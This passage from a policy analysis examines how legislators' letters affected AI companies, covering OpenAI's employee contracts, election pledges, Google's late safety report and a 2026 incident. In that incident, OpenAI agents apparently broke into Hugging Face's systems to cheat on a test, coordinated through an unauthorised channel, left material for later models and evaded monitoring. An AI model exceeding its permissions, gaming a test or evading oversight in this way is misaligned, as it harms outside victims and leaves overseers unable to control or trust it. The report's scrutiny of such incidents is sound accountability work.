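OpenAI made its main concession within days of the press report, before any senator had written. The letters may have contributed to the second notice and the new documents in July, but so may the SEC complaint. The whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI's contracts broke federal law by requiring staff to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and to give up government rewards for doing so. They wanted the SEC to take enforcement action, which was a more concrete threat than a letter from senators acting without a committee's backing. Warren and Trahan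 asked for copies of both notices. The date on the second would show whether OpenAI sent it before or after the Schatz letter.

Kwon's reply gave the senators a written commitment with an exception. Digital Watch's *OpenAI responds to US lawmakers’ concerns* reports that OpenAI could still enforce contracts in which the company and the employee had each agreed not to criticise the other. The general promise would not help employees who had negotiated such terms individually.

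Grassley (2024) asked OpenAI for evidence that would have been harder to replace with reassurance. He requested copies of its revised agreements and the number of SEC investigations into the company. He also asked how many times since 2023 employees had sought to disclose something to federal authorities, and whether OpenAI had let them. But he was the senior Republican on the Budget Committee when Democrats controlled the Senate, so he could not issue a subpoena on his own. His spokesperson said on 1 August that OpenAI had not yet provided the documents his staff had requested in July. The company responded in the press that its policy protected employees' right to go to any government agency and that it had updated its documents "accordingly". This addressed his first question but did not supply the agreements, and it is unclear whether he ever received them.

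Grassley's office also helped without needing a reply from OpenAI. Whistleblowers gave the office their letter to the SEC, and the office passed a copy to the Associated Press, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. A senator's office can make a complaint more credible and spread it more widely, though the *Washington Post* had this story first.

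Stephen Kohn, the whistleblowers' lawyer, called the Schatz letter's requests "not sufficient" to undo the chilling effect of OpenAI's contracts, because staff had absorbed a message about what the company would tolerate (Whistleblower Network News, *Following Whistleblower Disclosure, Senators Demand Answers from OpenAI*, 2024). Changing the contracts' wording would remove the legal threat, but employees might still stay silent for fear of harming their careers. Warren and Trahan's questions about the hotline came closer to testing whether employees felt safe speaking up.

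The affair's longest-lasting effect may be on legislation. Bullock and Arnold say the controversy helped convince lawmakers that AI staff needed legal protection and led to Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Congress has not passed. They credit the controversy as a whole, not the letters. They also point out that OpenAI's promise didn't stop other companies from writing the same terms into their own contracts, and that only a law could.

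### Early access for government testers

OpenAI's best defence is that it replied nearly two weeks before the deadline and offered the senators something substantive. It said it was negotiating to give the US AI Safety Institute, a government body that evaluated advanced models, early access to its next major model. Altman announced this publicly the day after Kwon replied, though he gave few details, according to VentureBeat's *Next OpenAI model will first undergo safety checks by U.S. government*. OpenAI already had a similar arrangement with the British government.

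The offer led to an agreement, announced by the institute on 29 August 2024, in which OpenAI agreed to provide access to major new models before and after their release. The senators probably deserve little credit for the agreement, because Altman described talks that were already under way, and Anthropic signed a similar agreement at the same time without having received the Schatz letter. The senators' question may have made OpenAI disclose the talks earlier.

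Early access also falls short of control, because a test can inform the government without binding the company. Warren and Trahan asked whether the institute would be able to delay or stop a release. Kwon had not promised it that power, and the senators had not asked him to.

Altman said OpenAI had never used its power under the contracts to cancel a critic's shares. A spokesperson acknowledged that the GPT-4o launch had been "stressful" for staff but denied that the company had cut corners. Both statements could be true without resolving the senators' main concerns. The threat of losing shares could silence employees even if OpenAI never carried it out, and the company could complete every planned test in a week that its testers considered too short.

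Companies also report on their promises when no legislator has asked. OpenAI (2025) published an account of its voluntary commitments in connection with an AI summit in Paris, saying that it used "external testing, rigorous evaluations, security and safety controls" and other safeguards. This wording would be boilerplate in a reply to a senator, so the vagueness of companies' replies to legislators isn't wholly a reaction to being questioned.

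### The same questions to 26 companies

Mark Warner, one of the five senators who signed the July letter to OpenAI, had already written to a broader group of companies. They had signed an accord in Munich in February 2024 promising to combat deceptive AI content in elections. Warner, who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, sent nine questions to 26 signatories on 14 May and gave them ten days to answer, according to the Office of Senator Warner's *Senate Intel Chairman Pushes Companies to Follow Through On Commitments* (2024).

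Senator Warner published the replies on 7 August. *Chairman Warner Shares Responses from AI Companies* (Office of Senator Warner, 2024) lists 20 companies that answered and four that didn't: Gen, Inflection, NetApp and Nota. GitHub and LinkedIn appear on neither list, perhaps because Microsoft, which owns both, answered for them.

Makanju (2024), OpenAI's vice-president of global affairs, replied five days after the deadline. She wrote that the company had attached a digital record of origin to images from its DALL·E 3 model, added an inaudible watermark to the output of an experimental voice model, and started a fund with Microsoft to teach election officials and older people about AI. She also volunteered that OpenAI's tool for recognising DALL·E 3 images was less reliable at telling them apart from images made by other companies' models.

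Makanju was much less forthcoming when Warner asked about results. He asked how many people had engaged with the companies' public education efforts. She said that ChatGPT sent Americans with questions about voting procedures to an official website, but did not say how many people had gone there. He also asked how victims of impersonation could report misuse of a company's models. She mentioned a way to report custom chatbots that broke the rules, which would not obviously help someone whose face or voice had been faked. She said the image tool had shown "high accuracy" in internal tests, but gave no rate.

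Warner found the same weakness across the industry. Many companies said they had clear policies against misuse, but he saw a "very concerning lack of specificity" about how they enforced them and with what resources. He was also disappointed that few offered users a clear way to report impersonation. His statement, made less than 100 days before the presidential election, mostly listed what the companies still had to do.

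Outsiders could compare the companies' answers because so many had faced the same questions. *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), by the Brennan Center, a policy institute for democracy and law, scored what the 27 signatories had reported about the accord's eight commitments. It found that 85 per cent of them had given Warner some information, and that companies addressed an average of 75 per cent of their commitments in their replies to him.

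Google's reply scored well because it gave verifiable details, including a €25 million contribution to a fact-checking fund. X, formerly Twitter, told Warner that its safety teams "remain alert to any attempt to manipulate the platform" but described no particular measures. The Brennan Center accepted all such claims without verifying them, so a company could score well by giving a full account of itself even if it hadn't kept its promises.

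The assessment also offers rare evidence of how much a senator's name adds to a request. Fewer than half of the signatories wrote a progress report for the accord's own website. When the Brennan Center asked all 27 for more information in December, 12 replied (44 per cent), about half Warner's response rate. The comparison isn't exact, because Warner wrote before the election, when the subject was urgent, and by December some companies may have felt they had already answered. Still, it suggests that a committee chair can get companies to respond when others can't, even without using legal power.

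Nothing in the replies shows that a company changed a product because Warner wrote to it. Most described projects already in progress, and the accord set no common measures for judging improvement. Warner obtained a public record of where companies were silent or vague, but he could do little about those willing to be seen that way.

### Google DeepMind's missing report

In August 2025 a group of British parliamentarians obtained a more awkward fact than any of the senators had. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, Google had promised to report publicly on its models' capabilities and risks, and to explain any part that governments or other outsiders played in testing. On 25 March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, without a safety report.

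Journalists were the first to notice that the safety report was missing. In early April a Google executive told TechCrunch that the release was "experimental" and that a report would follow when the model was ready for full production. By then Google had already made the model available to hundreds of millions of free users, according to TIME. On 9 April *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) described an apparent breach of the company's promises to governments. Google published a short document a week later and a fuller one on 28 April. The later document mentioned outside testers without naming them, and the campaign group PauseAI says that further reports up to June did not name them either.

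PauseAI's British branch then organised an open letter to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) lists 63 signatories from the House of Commons, the House of Lords and the parliaments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. Volunteers had emailed their representatives to ask them to sign. It was not a parliamentary inquiry, and the signatories had no power to make Hassabis reply. They made three demands:

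1. Google should treat a model as deployed once the public can use it.
2. It should publish a timetable for the safety reports on all future models.
3. It should name the government agencies and outside organisations that test each model, and say when they do so.

The signatories accused Google of failing to honour its commitments, but their case is stronger on some points than on others. The promise to report publicly set no deadline, so Google could argue that a late report still fulfilled it. Google had also agreed to assess risks before deployment, but to use independent evaluators only "as appropriate". The case is stronger on disclosure, because Google had promised to explain governments' role in testing and then declined to do so when journalists asked.

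The parliamentarians gave TIME the letter before publication, and Google responded to the magazine. A spokesperson said the company had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with the UK AI Security Institute, the government's testing body, and with outside experts including Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. Google also said the institute had received the model only after its release on 25 March.

These details were new, and the timing makes the original complaint more serious, because testers who receive a model after the public does cannot warn the company against releasing it. The signatures probably helped to get a response, since Google had previously left a journalist's question on the subject unanswered, but a reporter also had to question the company.

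On the same day, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) quoted the company as saying that its models underwent rigorous checks "as part of our development process", including by the institute, and that Gemini 2.5 was "no exception". Without the date that TIME obtained, a reader would naturally assume that the institute had tested the model before its release.

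Google therefore met part of the third demand, for one model and through the press. It insisted to both publications that it was fulfilling its commitments, but the statements they quote contain neither a new definition of deployment nor a timetable for future reports. The letter also did not prompt the safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google had published four months earlier.

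## What did Congress learn about the 2026 Hugging Face incident?

Congress learned a good deal about the Hugging Face incident, but nearly all of it came from public reports by OpenAI and outside investigators. OpenAI's written reply to legislators appears to have added almost nothing. The letters were more useful for showing what OpenAI would not disclose, such as how often its models had previously exceeded their permissions.

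In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an online platform that hosts AI models and datasets, to cheat on a cybersecurity test they were taking. No person had told them to attack another company.

Hugging Face raised the alarm about its own breach on 16 July, when it announced that it suspected an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks with little human supervision) had broken into its systems. OpenAI acknowledged its role five days later, according to a letter from the Office of Rep. Greg Casar (2026). Hugging Face's claim was easy to believe because a company has little reason to invent a failure of its own security.

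It also came late. OpenAI later disclosed in a technical report that an internal team had noticed related behaviour in late May, and that agents had broken into OpenAI's own research systems as well. If the agents had attacked only OpenAI, there would have been no outside victim to complain, and legislators might never have heard about the attack.

### Letters and disclosures

The order of events shows how much OpenAI had already done or promised before legislators wrote.

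| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in |
| 21 July | OpenAI acknowledges its models' role |
| 24 July | OpenAI promises a public technical report |
| 29 July | Outside investigators begin work at OpenAI |
| 31 July | Two leaders of a House subcommittee ask OpenAI for a briefing |
| 6 August | OpenAI presents some findings at Black Hat, a security conference |
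| 10 August | Representative Greg Casar and 28 colleagues send OpenAI 23 questions |
| 26 August | OpenAI and the outside investigators publish their reports |
| 31 August | OpenAI replies to Casar and his colleagues |
| 2 September | Casar lists nine matters that OpenAI has not answered |
| 9 September | Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal each write to OpenAI |
| 10 September | The press reports a request from Senator Chris Van Hollen |
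| 30 September | A Senate subcommittee holds a hearing without OpenAI's chief executive |

After people in the industry called for more information, OpenAI promised its technical report in a statement quoted in Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). In a 29 July update to its original announcement, OpenAI (2026) added that METR and Redwood Research, which both study the risks of advanced AI, were assessing the models' behaviour. Congress therefore can't take credit for the existence of either report.

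The first congressional letter had the most formal authority behind it. Andy Ogles and Delia Ramirez, the Republican chair and senior Democrat of the House subcommittee on cybersecurity, asked for a briefing on how OpenAI had failed to detect and stop the activity in real time. House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) published the request, but there appears to be no public account of whether the briefing took place or what OpenAI told the subcommittee.

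Casar's letter was more detailed, but its signatories had less power. All 29 were Democrats in a chamber with a Republican majority, and they wrote as individual members. They asked OpenAI to answer by 24 August and to publish its logs, the records of what the agents had done. They also called for hearings and a full congressional investigation. The Star's *US House Democrats press Anthropic, OpenAI about rogue AI agents* (2026) notes that the letter drew on a Reuters report that monitoring systems had been disconnected in earlier tests. Like the senators who wrote to OpenAI in 2024, Casar and his colleagues were partly asking the company to confirm what journalists had found.

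### What the August reports revealed

The two reports of 26 August showed that the incident was larger and began earlier than OpenAI first disclosed. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a Redwood researcher, found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a channel they were not supposed to have. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Many recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task but carried on.

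OpenAI supplied most of the history. Its security tools raised an alert on 27 June, but staff on duty advised that there was no need to stop the test. After a second alert on 5 July, the company took the affected system offline and made repairs, then resumed testing on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) led with these missed warnings.

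Casar later wrote that OpenAI had let its tests continue after each alert. That is accurate for 27 June but leaves out the interruption and repairs in July. The July decision could still have been a serious mistake, but a different one, because OpenAI had tried to fix the problem and overestimated its success.

OpenAI also disclosed that a second internal model had used material left by the earlier agents to regain control of part of the company's research systems. The model was from the same family as Astra, OpenAI's next major release, though OpenAI had trained it differently. The connection to Astra mattered to legislators because OpenAI had described the main model behind the break-in as a prototype it never meant to release.

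The letter of 10 August may have influenced what OpenAI put in its report. Casar and his colleagues had asked, for example, whether the company was describing two models or two versions of one model, and OpenAI made clear in the report that there were two models. But they had also pointed out that public reporting was unclear on this, so OpenAI had a reason to explain it anyway. Drafts of the report from before and after 10 August would help show whether the letter influenced it, but OpenAI has not published any.

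### How OpenAI answered the 23 questions

OpenAI replied a week after the deadline. Casar's follow-up dates the reply to 31 August, but The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026) gives 2 September, citing his office. OpenAI did not provide the logs. According to Casar (2026), it referred the legislators to its Black Hat presentation, its post of 26 August, the METR and Redwood investigation, and reports by Hugging Face and a software supplier.

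The table counts answers found in OpenAI's reply and in the reports OpenAI published or cited. Its account of what was missing comes mostly from Casar's follow-up. An answer is specific if it addresses the main point of the question, and partial if it omits something important that the legislators asked for.

| Question | Answer | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1. What was the timeline, and what data did the models take? | Detailed dates, but no full account of what became of the data | Partial |
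| 2. Which models took part? | GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model, identified only by a label | Partial |
| 3. Does OpenAI use the same versions internally? | A small number of staff used the internal model for research | Partial |
| 4. How often had such models reached the internet without permission? | Some examples, but no total | Missing |
| 5. When could OpenAI have stopped the incident? | Its current monitoring would have raised an alert more than a day before the break-in | Specific |
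| 6. Had anyone warned OpenAI of the risk? | An internal team saw related activity in late May, but it is unclear whether anyone gave a warning | Partial |
| 7. How will it prevent a repeat, and will it guarantee this? | New controls, but no guarantee | Partial |
| 8. Was it monitoring the agents? | Its monitors of models' reasoning were not running, but it did not address reports of disconnected monitoring in earlier tests | Partial |
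| 9. Did it know that the model could move between servers? | Staff had found similar activity by 27 June, but it is unclear what they concluded | Partial |
| 10. When did it learn that models could escape their test environments? | Late May, with repairs in early July | Specific |
| 11. How had it classified the models' risks? | Nothing | Missing |
| 12. Why did the agents attack, and what were their instructions? | An explanation of their motives, but not the full instructions or scoring incentives | Partial |
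| 13. How often had internal models exceeded their permissions in the past year? | No total | Missing |
| 14. Did the models have the same safeguards as public ones? | No, the tests ran with reduced safeguards | Specific |
| 15. Did any model try to undermine control of later models? | Examples of messages and material left for other agents, but no assurance that the list is complete | Partial |
| 16. What unknown software flaws did the models find, and whom did OpenAI tell? | It told the software's developer, but named no government agency | Partial |
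| 17. Which other outside accounts did models access? | Some details, but one affected service remains unnamed | Partial |
| 18. Were there other incidents, and has it found them all? | Earlier activity in May, but no assurance that it has found everything | Partial |
| 19. Has it paused training? | Yes, with details of what it stopped and what remains on hold | Specific |
| 20. Are its forthcoming models related to those involved? | One internal model was related to Astra, but the main model's relationship is unclear | Partial |
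| 21. What are its rules for reporting incidents, and did it follow them? | A description of its response plan, but no agency that it informed | Partial |
| 22. How will it comply with its own safety plan? | More monitoring and training, but not which safeguards the plan had required | Partial |
| 23. What does it still not know? | It is still reviewing how it handled the early signs | Partial |

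On this reading, OpenAI gave four specific answers, sixteen partial ones and three that did not address the question. Counting only the text of the reply would probably lower its score.

Two of the three missing answers would have been totals, and the third a risk rating with a date and the name of whoever assigned it. OpenAI described individual events at length, but a legislator still could not tell whether they were rare. The company's detailed account of the July break-in may even distract from this gap, because a reader can learn almost everything about that event without learning how many smaller incidents came before it.

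Casar's nine unanswered matters cover much the same ground. They are:

- how often models had reached the internet without permission;
- the reported cases of disconnected monitoring;
- the models' risk classification and the safeguards it required;
- how often internal models had exceeded their limits in the past year, and whom OpenAI told;
- whether OpenAI had informed law enforcement or any other government body;
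- the agents' instructions and scoring incentives;
- whether OpenAI had identified every unauthorised action;
- what became of the stolen credentials and data;
- whether OpenAI would guarantee no recurrence and hold back on self-improving AI until it could.

The last item is weaker than the others because no developer could honestly guarantee that such an incident would never recur, so silence on that point reveals little. But OpenAI could have said, without disclosing a trade secret or a security flaw, whether it had told the government.

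Casar and his colleagues asked how OpenAI would comply with its safety plan, given that its models had coordinated an attack over several days. Their questions again raised the issue behind the Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI had answered by arguing that the model could not operate independently for long periods. OpenAI had a reason to avoid a direct answer this time, because it could have become evidence in a dispute about whether the company had broken state law.

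The letter's format also made it easier for OpenAI to give partial answers. Its 23 questions contained 33 lettered sub-questions, and some asked for both a date and a promise, so OpenAI could answer the easier half and leave the rest. A shorter letter asking only for the missing totals would have covered less, but it would have been harder to answer by pointing to a report.

There is a reasonable case against publishing the logs in full, because the agents had shared stolen credentials and working methods of attack, and their written reasoning might help competitors copy OpenAI's models. But these risks don't explain why OpenAI could not have shown committee staff selected logs in private or published a redacted set. It had already shown outside investigators more than a thousand transcripts.

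### What the letters added

Little in OpenAI's reply appears to have been new. Reuters' *OpenAI Building 'Automated Shutdown' Capabilities For AI Tools, Letter To Lawmakers Says* (2026) highlighted that the company was developing automated shutdown, would monitor its agents more closely, and had made it harder for models to reach the internet during tests. OpenAI had published all three points on 26 August. Casar quotes a footnote in the reply referring to "earlier training and evaluation activities in May and June 2026", but the technical report had already described some of those activities.

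By 9 September, outside researchers had also discovered nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website, left by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's, according to a letter from the Office of Sen. Blumenthal (2026). The researchers suggested that OpenAI had known about the posts by June. If they were right, OpenAI had left out information directly relevant to the question about earlier incidents. Blumenthal asked when OpenAI had found out about the posts and why it had not disclosed them.

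The letters therefore produced a reply, but little or no new information about the break-in. They also led to a public list of gaps that later inquiries could use. Casar's list made it obvious that OpenAI's long technical report gave no annual total of similar events, which a reader might easily have missed before 2 September.

### The limits of the outside investigation

METR and Redwood could examine evidence that no legislator had seen, but OpenAI decided much of what they could investigate. Two METR employees and one Redwood researcher spent six days at the company over three visits. METR reports that OpenAI chose the period to be covered, 26 June to 13 July. Almost all the transcripts they reviewed came from 7 July or later.

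The investigators did not examine two important parts of the story, the earlier incidents during training and the agents' attack on OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. They also did not assess how OpenAI had run its investigation or whether its planned repairs would work. They were better able to describe how the agents behaved in a single week than to explain why the company had failed to stop them.

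OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report, except for a general description of the terms of the work. It limited direct quotations from the models' reasoning to thirty, for commercial reasons, and cut some details about how the main model had been trained and used. METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where noted in the report. This gives readers some assurance, but they have to trust METR's judgement of what was important.

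The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, so they used AI agents to analyse most of the material. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. METR found several errors in the agents' work and could not rule out that the agents had misled the investigators, though it noticed no specific case of lying. It said it could not have done the investigation in the time available without AI.

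METR also acknowledged a conflict of interest that would be hard to remove from any voluntary arrangement. METR depends on good relationships with AI companies and did not want to discourage them from inviting investigators in future. This influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stood by its conclusions. It took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at about $400,000.

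Some criticism overstated the limits on access. Blumenthal cited a *New York Times* report that OpenAI had provided data for only one week. The agreed period was two and a half weeks, although almost all the transcripts came from the final week. OpenAI also became more open as the work went on. It first gave the team about 285 selected transcripts, then supplied 1,196 chosen by a broader search after METR questioned whether the first set was complete. METR said OpenAI was "very forthcoming" in answering its questions.

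Casar had a stronger case when he argued that six days of access for chosen investigators was no substitute for public release. The investigators saw evidence that Congress had not seen, but they worked under an agreement with OpenAI and had no duty to answer Congress's questions. METR itself called for deeper investigations. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, these would require investigators to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour.

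### Anthropic's reply

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed incidents of its own, in which three of its models had gained access to the systems of three real organisations during tests run with Irregular, an outside evaluator. On 10 August, 22 of the legislators who had written to OpenAI sent Anthropic a separate letter with 17 questions, which the Office of Rep. Greg Casar (2026) published.

Anthropic replied on 24 August, the day of the deadline. Casar (2026) judged that it had not fully answered most of the questions. As with OpenAI, he was particularly dissatisfied that Anthropic had not said how often its internal models had exceeded their limits in the past year. Anthropic had found the three incidents by reviewing 141,006 test runs, but it did not say which models or period the runs covered, so a legislator could not tell whether three was a reassuring number.

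One of the legislators' questions seems to have produced new information. Anthropic had explained that its models wrongly believed they were in a simulation, and the legislators asked whether it had tested this explanation in any way other than reading the models' reasoning. They had reason to ask, because Anthropic's own research had found that such reasoning often omits what drives a model's behaviour. Anthropic replied that it had run follow-up experiments but said very little about the results. Knowing that these experiments existed, Casar could then ask for the findings.

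The reply also gave 23 July as the date Anthropic began its review, two days after OpenAI's announcement. CFO Dive had already reported that the OpenAI incident prompted the review, so the date added little at most. But it did support Casar's most damaging point, that Anthropic had missed the earliest incident for about three months and might not have found it without another company's disclosure.

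Casar's follow-up to Anthropic made better use of the evidence than his first letter could, because he had written to both companies and could use OpenAI's more open answer as a standard for Anthropic. OpenAI had disclosed that its staff saw warning signs in May, so he asked whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular had noticed unusual network traffic before the review. OpenAI had also paused a large training run, and he asked whether Anthropic would do the same. He wanted Anthropic to commit to a report as detailed as OpenAI's, with METR's findings in full.

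### After the deadlines

Casar gave OpenAI and Anthropic until 15 September to answer fully (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses*, 2026). No further letter to him from either company appears to be public.

Two senators had meanwhile taken up the matter. Blumenthal sent OpenAI seven questions and asked for answers by 24 September. He requested a list of every incident in which its agents had escaped containment, and asked whether the company had refused any request from METR or Redwood. He also asked when OpenAI had told its board's safety committee about the breaches, and whether it had rejected any of the committee's recommendations. METR could check some of OpenAI's answers about access, so misleading answers there would be riskier than a misleading general assurance about safety.

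Hawley's inquiry carried more legal weight than Casar's. Hawley opened a formal investigation as chair of the Senate subcommittee on disaster management, while Casar wrote as an individual member, so a false answer to Hawley's subcommittee would be legally riskier. Hawley sent 16 questions and a wide request for documents, with responses due on 1 October. Axios' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* reports that he called OpenAI's handling of the test "reckless" and complained that the company had redacted important details.

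Hawley also asked for internal communications and the reasoning behind leaders' decisions, according to *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026). These could show who decided to resume testing on 7 July and what they knew at the time, which the technical report largely leaves out.

Van Hollen called on OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to give federal cybersecurity agencies information that would let them assess the safety of the company's models, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026). That access could have been more useful than another letter of questions, because the agencies' experts could check technical claims that a senator's staff could not.

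OpenAI's immediate response to the senators was boilerplate. A spokesperson told the press that the incident was "an important moment for AI safety" and that the company had already published a detailed report. No later written answer to Hawley, Blumenthal or Van Hollen appears to be public, though OpenAI may have sent them documents or briefed them privately.

On 30 September, the day before Hawley's deadline, his subcommittee held a hearing on attacks by AI agents. Hawley said Altman had declined an invitation to testify (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). The subcommittee heard from AI researchers, legal scholars and cybersecurity experts (LaCasse, *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*).

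These witnesses could explain the published findings but could not speak for OpenAI's management, so the senators had no one to ask about the missing totals or the decision to resume testing. The senators spent much of their time discussing what the law should be. Hawley argued that developers should pay for damage their systems cause and, according to *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026), wanted them to face product-liability standards. Senators disagreed about whether slowing AI would give China the lead.

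After Altman did not appear, Hawley could seek a subpoena, but no subpoena to OpenAI or Anthropic over these incidents appears to be public. Casar also joined other House members in asking the Speaker, Mike Johnson, to arrange hearings at which AI chief executives would testify under oath. Casar, Ramirez and their colleagues were in the minority party, so they could request hearings but not schedule them.

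### Changes at OpenAI

OpenAI changed its conduct substantially after the incident, but its emergency measures came before the earliest of these letters. According to OpenAI, it stopped the test and cut off the affected research environment's internet access on 20 July. By 23 July it had shut down work involving the internal model's family, apart from one version that it found and stopped on 29 July. On 25 July it halted all training and use of the main model. The House subcommittee wrote on 31 July.

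The longer-term measures are harder to date. OpenAI announced in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it now required automated monitoring of models' written reasoning during training and tests that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. When a monitor raises one of the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. OpenAI also said it was strengthening the isolation of its tests and was training models to stop when a task is impossible.

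All this appeared after Casar's first letter but before the reply to it. Other pressures were at least as strong. The company had suffered a serious failure in its own research systems, and state attorneys general (2026) had told it on 4 August to preserve evidence because it might have broken the law. OpenAI also said it was responding to Astra's growing capabilities. The letter may have added urgency, but no measure can be traced to it.

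Automated shutdown is the clearest example of how a letter can be credited with a plan that already existed. News coverage of the reply led with automated shutdown, but The Next Web pointed out that the company had already described the work in public. The work also did not yet count as changed conduct, because on 26 August fully autonomous shutdown was still an "end goal" and responders had to decide whether to pause a test.

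OpenAI said it had put much of the new monitoring in place, and estimated that its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That is encouraging, but the estimate is OpenAI's own. The company also improved its monitoring methods knowing what the agents had done in this incident, and a future one may look different.

A new model could also weaken this protection. According to Sen. Blumenthal's office, OpenAI disclosed when it launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September that the model was "less monitorable". Blumenthal asked why the company had released it only weeks after discovering that its agents had tried to evade oversight. Legislators need to look at a company's later products as well as its repairs, because OpenAI could install every monitor it had promised and still become harder to oversee if the monitors worked less well on its newest model.

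### A demand for a pause, and several bills

On 10 August, the same day Casar wrote, Senator Bernie Sanders sent a letter asking the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to pause AI development and warning that the Senate would act if they did not. TechSpot's *Bernie Sanders tells OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta to pause AI development* (2026) describes the recent incidents as a main reason for the letter.

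None of the three companies appears to have adopted the pause he demanded. OpenAI had already suspended some training and, the week before his letter, had said it was slowing Astra's release, but it launched the model less than four weeks after the letter. In late August its largest planned training run of one kind was still on hold, but the company described this as a way to test its safeguards before continuing.

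Sanders's threat was probably not credible. He was in the Senate minority, and a complete halt would have needed the support of many colleagues who worried about falling behind China. By Feinstein's reasoning, the companies had little reason to comply. In September, Sanders announced a bill to ban "superintelligent AI" and pause advanced development until a federal regulator had set safety rules. Casar was to sponsor the House version.

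Other proposals were more limited. Within days of OpenAI's disclosure, legislators proposed the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the homeland security secretary order a company to shut down a dangerous model after certain incidents. In early September the bill was still in a House committee. The European Commission already has a related power to restrict models on the EU market or withdraw them from it. At the end of July, CFO Dive reported a call for Congress to hold hearings and advance another proposal, the FRONTIER Act.

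In the Senate, Blumenthal promoted his Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would make independent audits mandatory. The restrictions on METR supported his case, because they had kept a voluntary auditor from examining some of the most important events. By mid-September, Senate negotiators were also discussing a "duty of care" for AI developers. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reports that the duty could let the commerce secretary demand proof that companies were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm.

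None of these proposals appears to have become law. The incident prompted the Kill Switch Act before Casar sent any questions, so the letters did little to start the legislative effort. They may have strengthened the case for it, because a bill's sponsor could now point to a company that had published a long account of one failure, declined to give a count of the others, and faced no penalty for not answering.

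## Did inquiries into chatbots and children change the products?

AI companies made their chatbots more restrictive for children in 2025 and 2026, and inquiries by legislators and regulators probably sped this up. But a journalist's questions and a lawsuit appear to have prompted two of the three main changes. Meta deleted some of its internal chatbot rules after a reporter asked about them, and OpenAI promised parental controls on the day a dead teenager's parents sued it. Inquiries are more likely to have prompted the third change, Character.AI's decision to stop under-18s from chatting freely with its characters.

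Character.AI makes companion chatbots, which talk to users as a friend, partner or fictional character. Tech Policy Press' *Critical Questions for Congress in Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* cites a finding that 72 per cent of teenagers had used a companion chatbot at least once, and that about a third relied on them for social interaction or relationships.

### Two years of pressure

| Date | Lawsuits, inquiries and other events | Product changes |
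|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Megan Garcia sues Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son | Character.AI announces new safety features |
| December 2024 | Two Texas families sue Character.AI | Character.AI introduces a separate model for under-18s |
| 2 April 2025 | Senators Alex Padilla and Peter Welch write to three companion chatbot companies | |
| Early August 2025 | Reuters asks Meta about its internal chatbot rules | Meta deletes passages allowing romantic talk with children |
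| 14 August 2025 | Reuters publishes its report | |
| 15 August 2025 | Senator Josh Hawley opens an investigation of Meta | |
| 25 August 2025 | 44 state attorneys general warn AI companies about harm to children | |
| 26 August 2025 | Adam Raine's parents sue OpenAI over his suicide | OpenAI says it will introduce parental controls |
| 29 August 2025 | | Meta says it is training its chatbots to avoid romance and self-harm with teenagers |
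| 10 September 2025 | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) orders seven companies to report on their chatbots | |
| 16 September 2025 | Three parents testify to Hawley's subcommittee | OpenAI announces plans to estimate users' ages |
| 18 September 2025 | Hawley asks five companies for documents by 17 October | |
| 29 September 2025 | | OpenAI launches parental controls |
| 13 October 2025 | California's governor signs SB 243, a law on companion chatbots | |
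| 17 October 2025 | | Meta announces parental controls for its AI characters |
| 28 October 2025 | Senators announce the GUARD Act, a bill to keep minors off companion chatbots | |
| 29 October 2025 | | Character.AI says it will end open-ended chats for under-18s by 25 November |
| January 2026 | SB 243 takes effect; Meta's internal documents become public in a lawsuit by New Mexico | Meta says it will pause teenagers' access to its AI characters |
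| June 2026 | Florida sues OpenAI; House members write to OpenAI and Google DeepMind | |
| 18 August 2026 | | OpenAI announces ChatGPT for Teens |
| 12 October 2026 | Character.AI files for bankruptcy | |
| November 2026 | Oregon sues OpenAI | |

Most of these events fall between August and October 2025, when the companies faced parents, journalists, state prosecutors, the FTC and senators at the same time. It is therefore unusually hard to tell what caused each change, though the order of events rules out some explanations.

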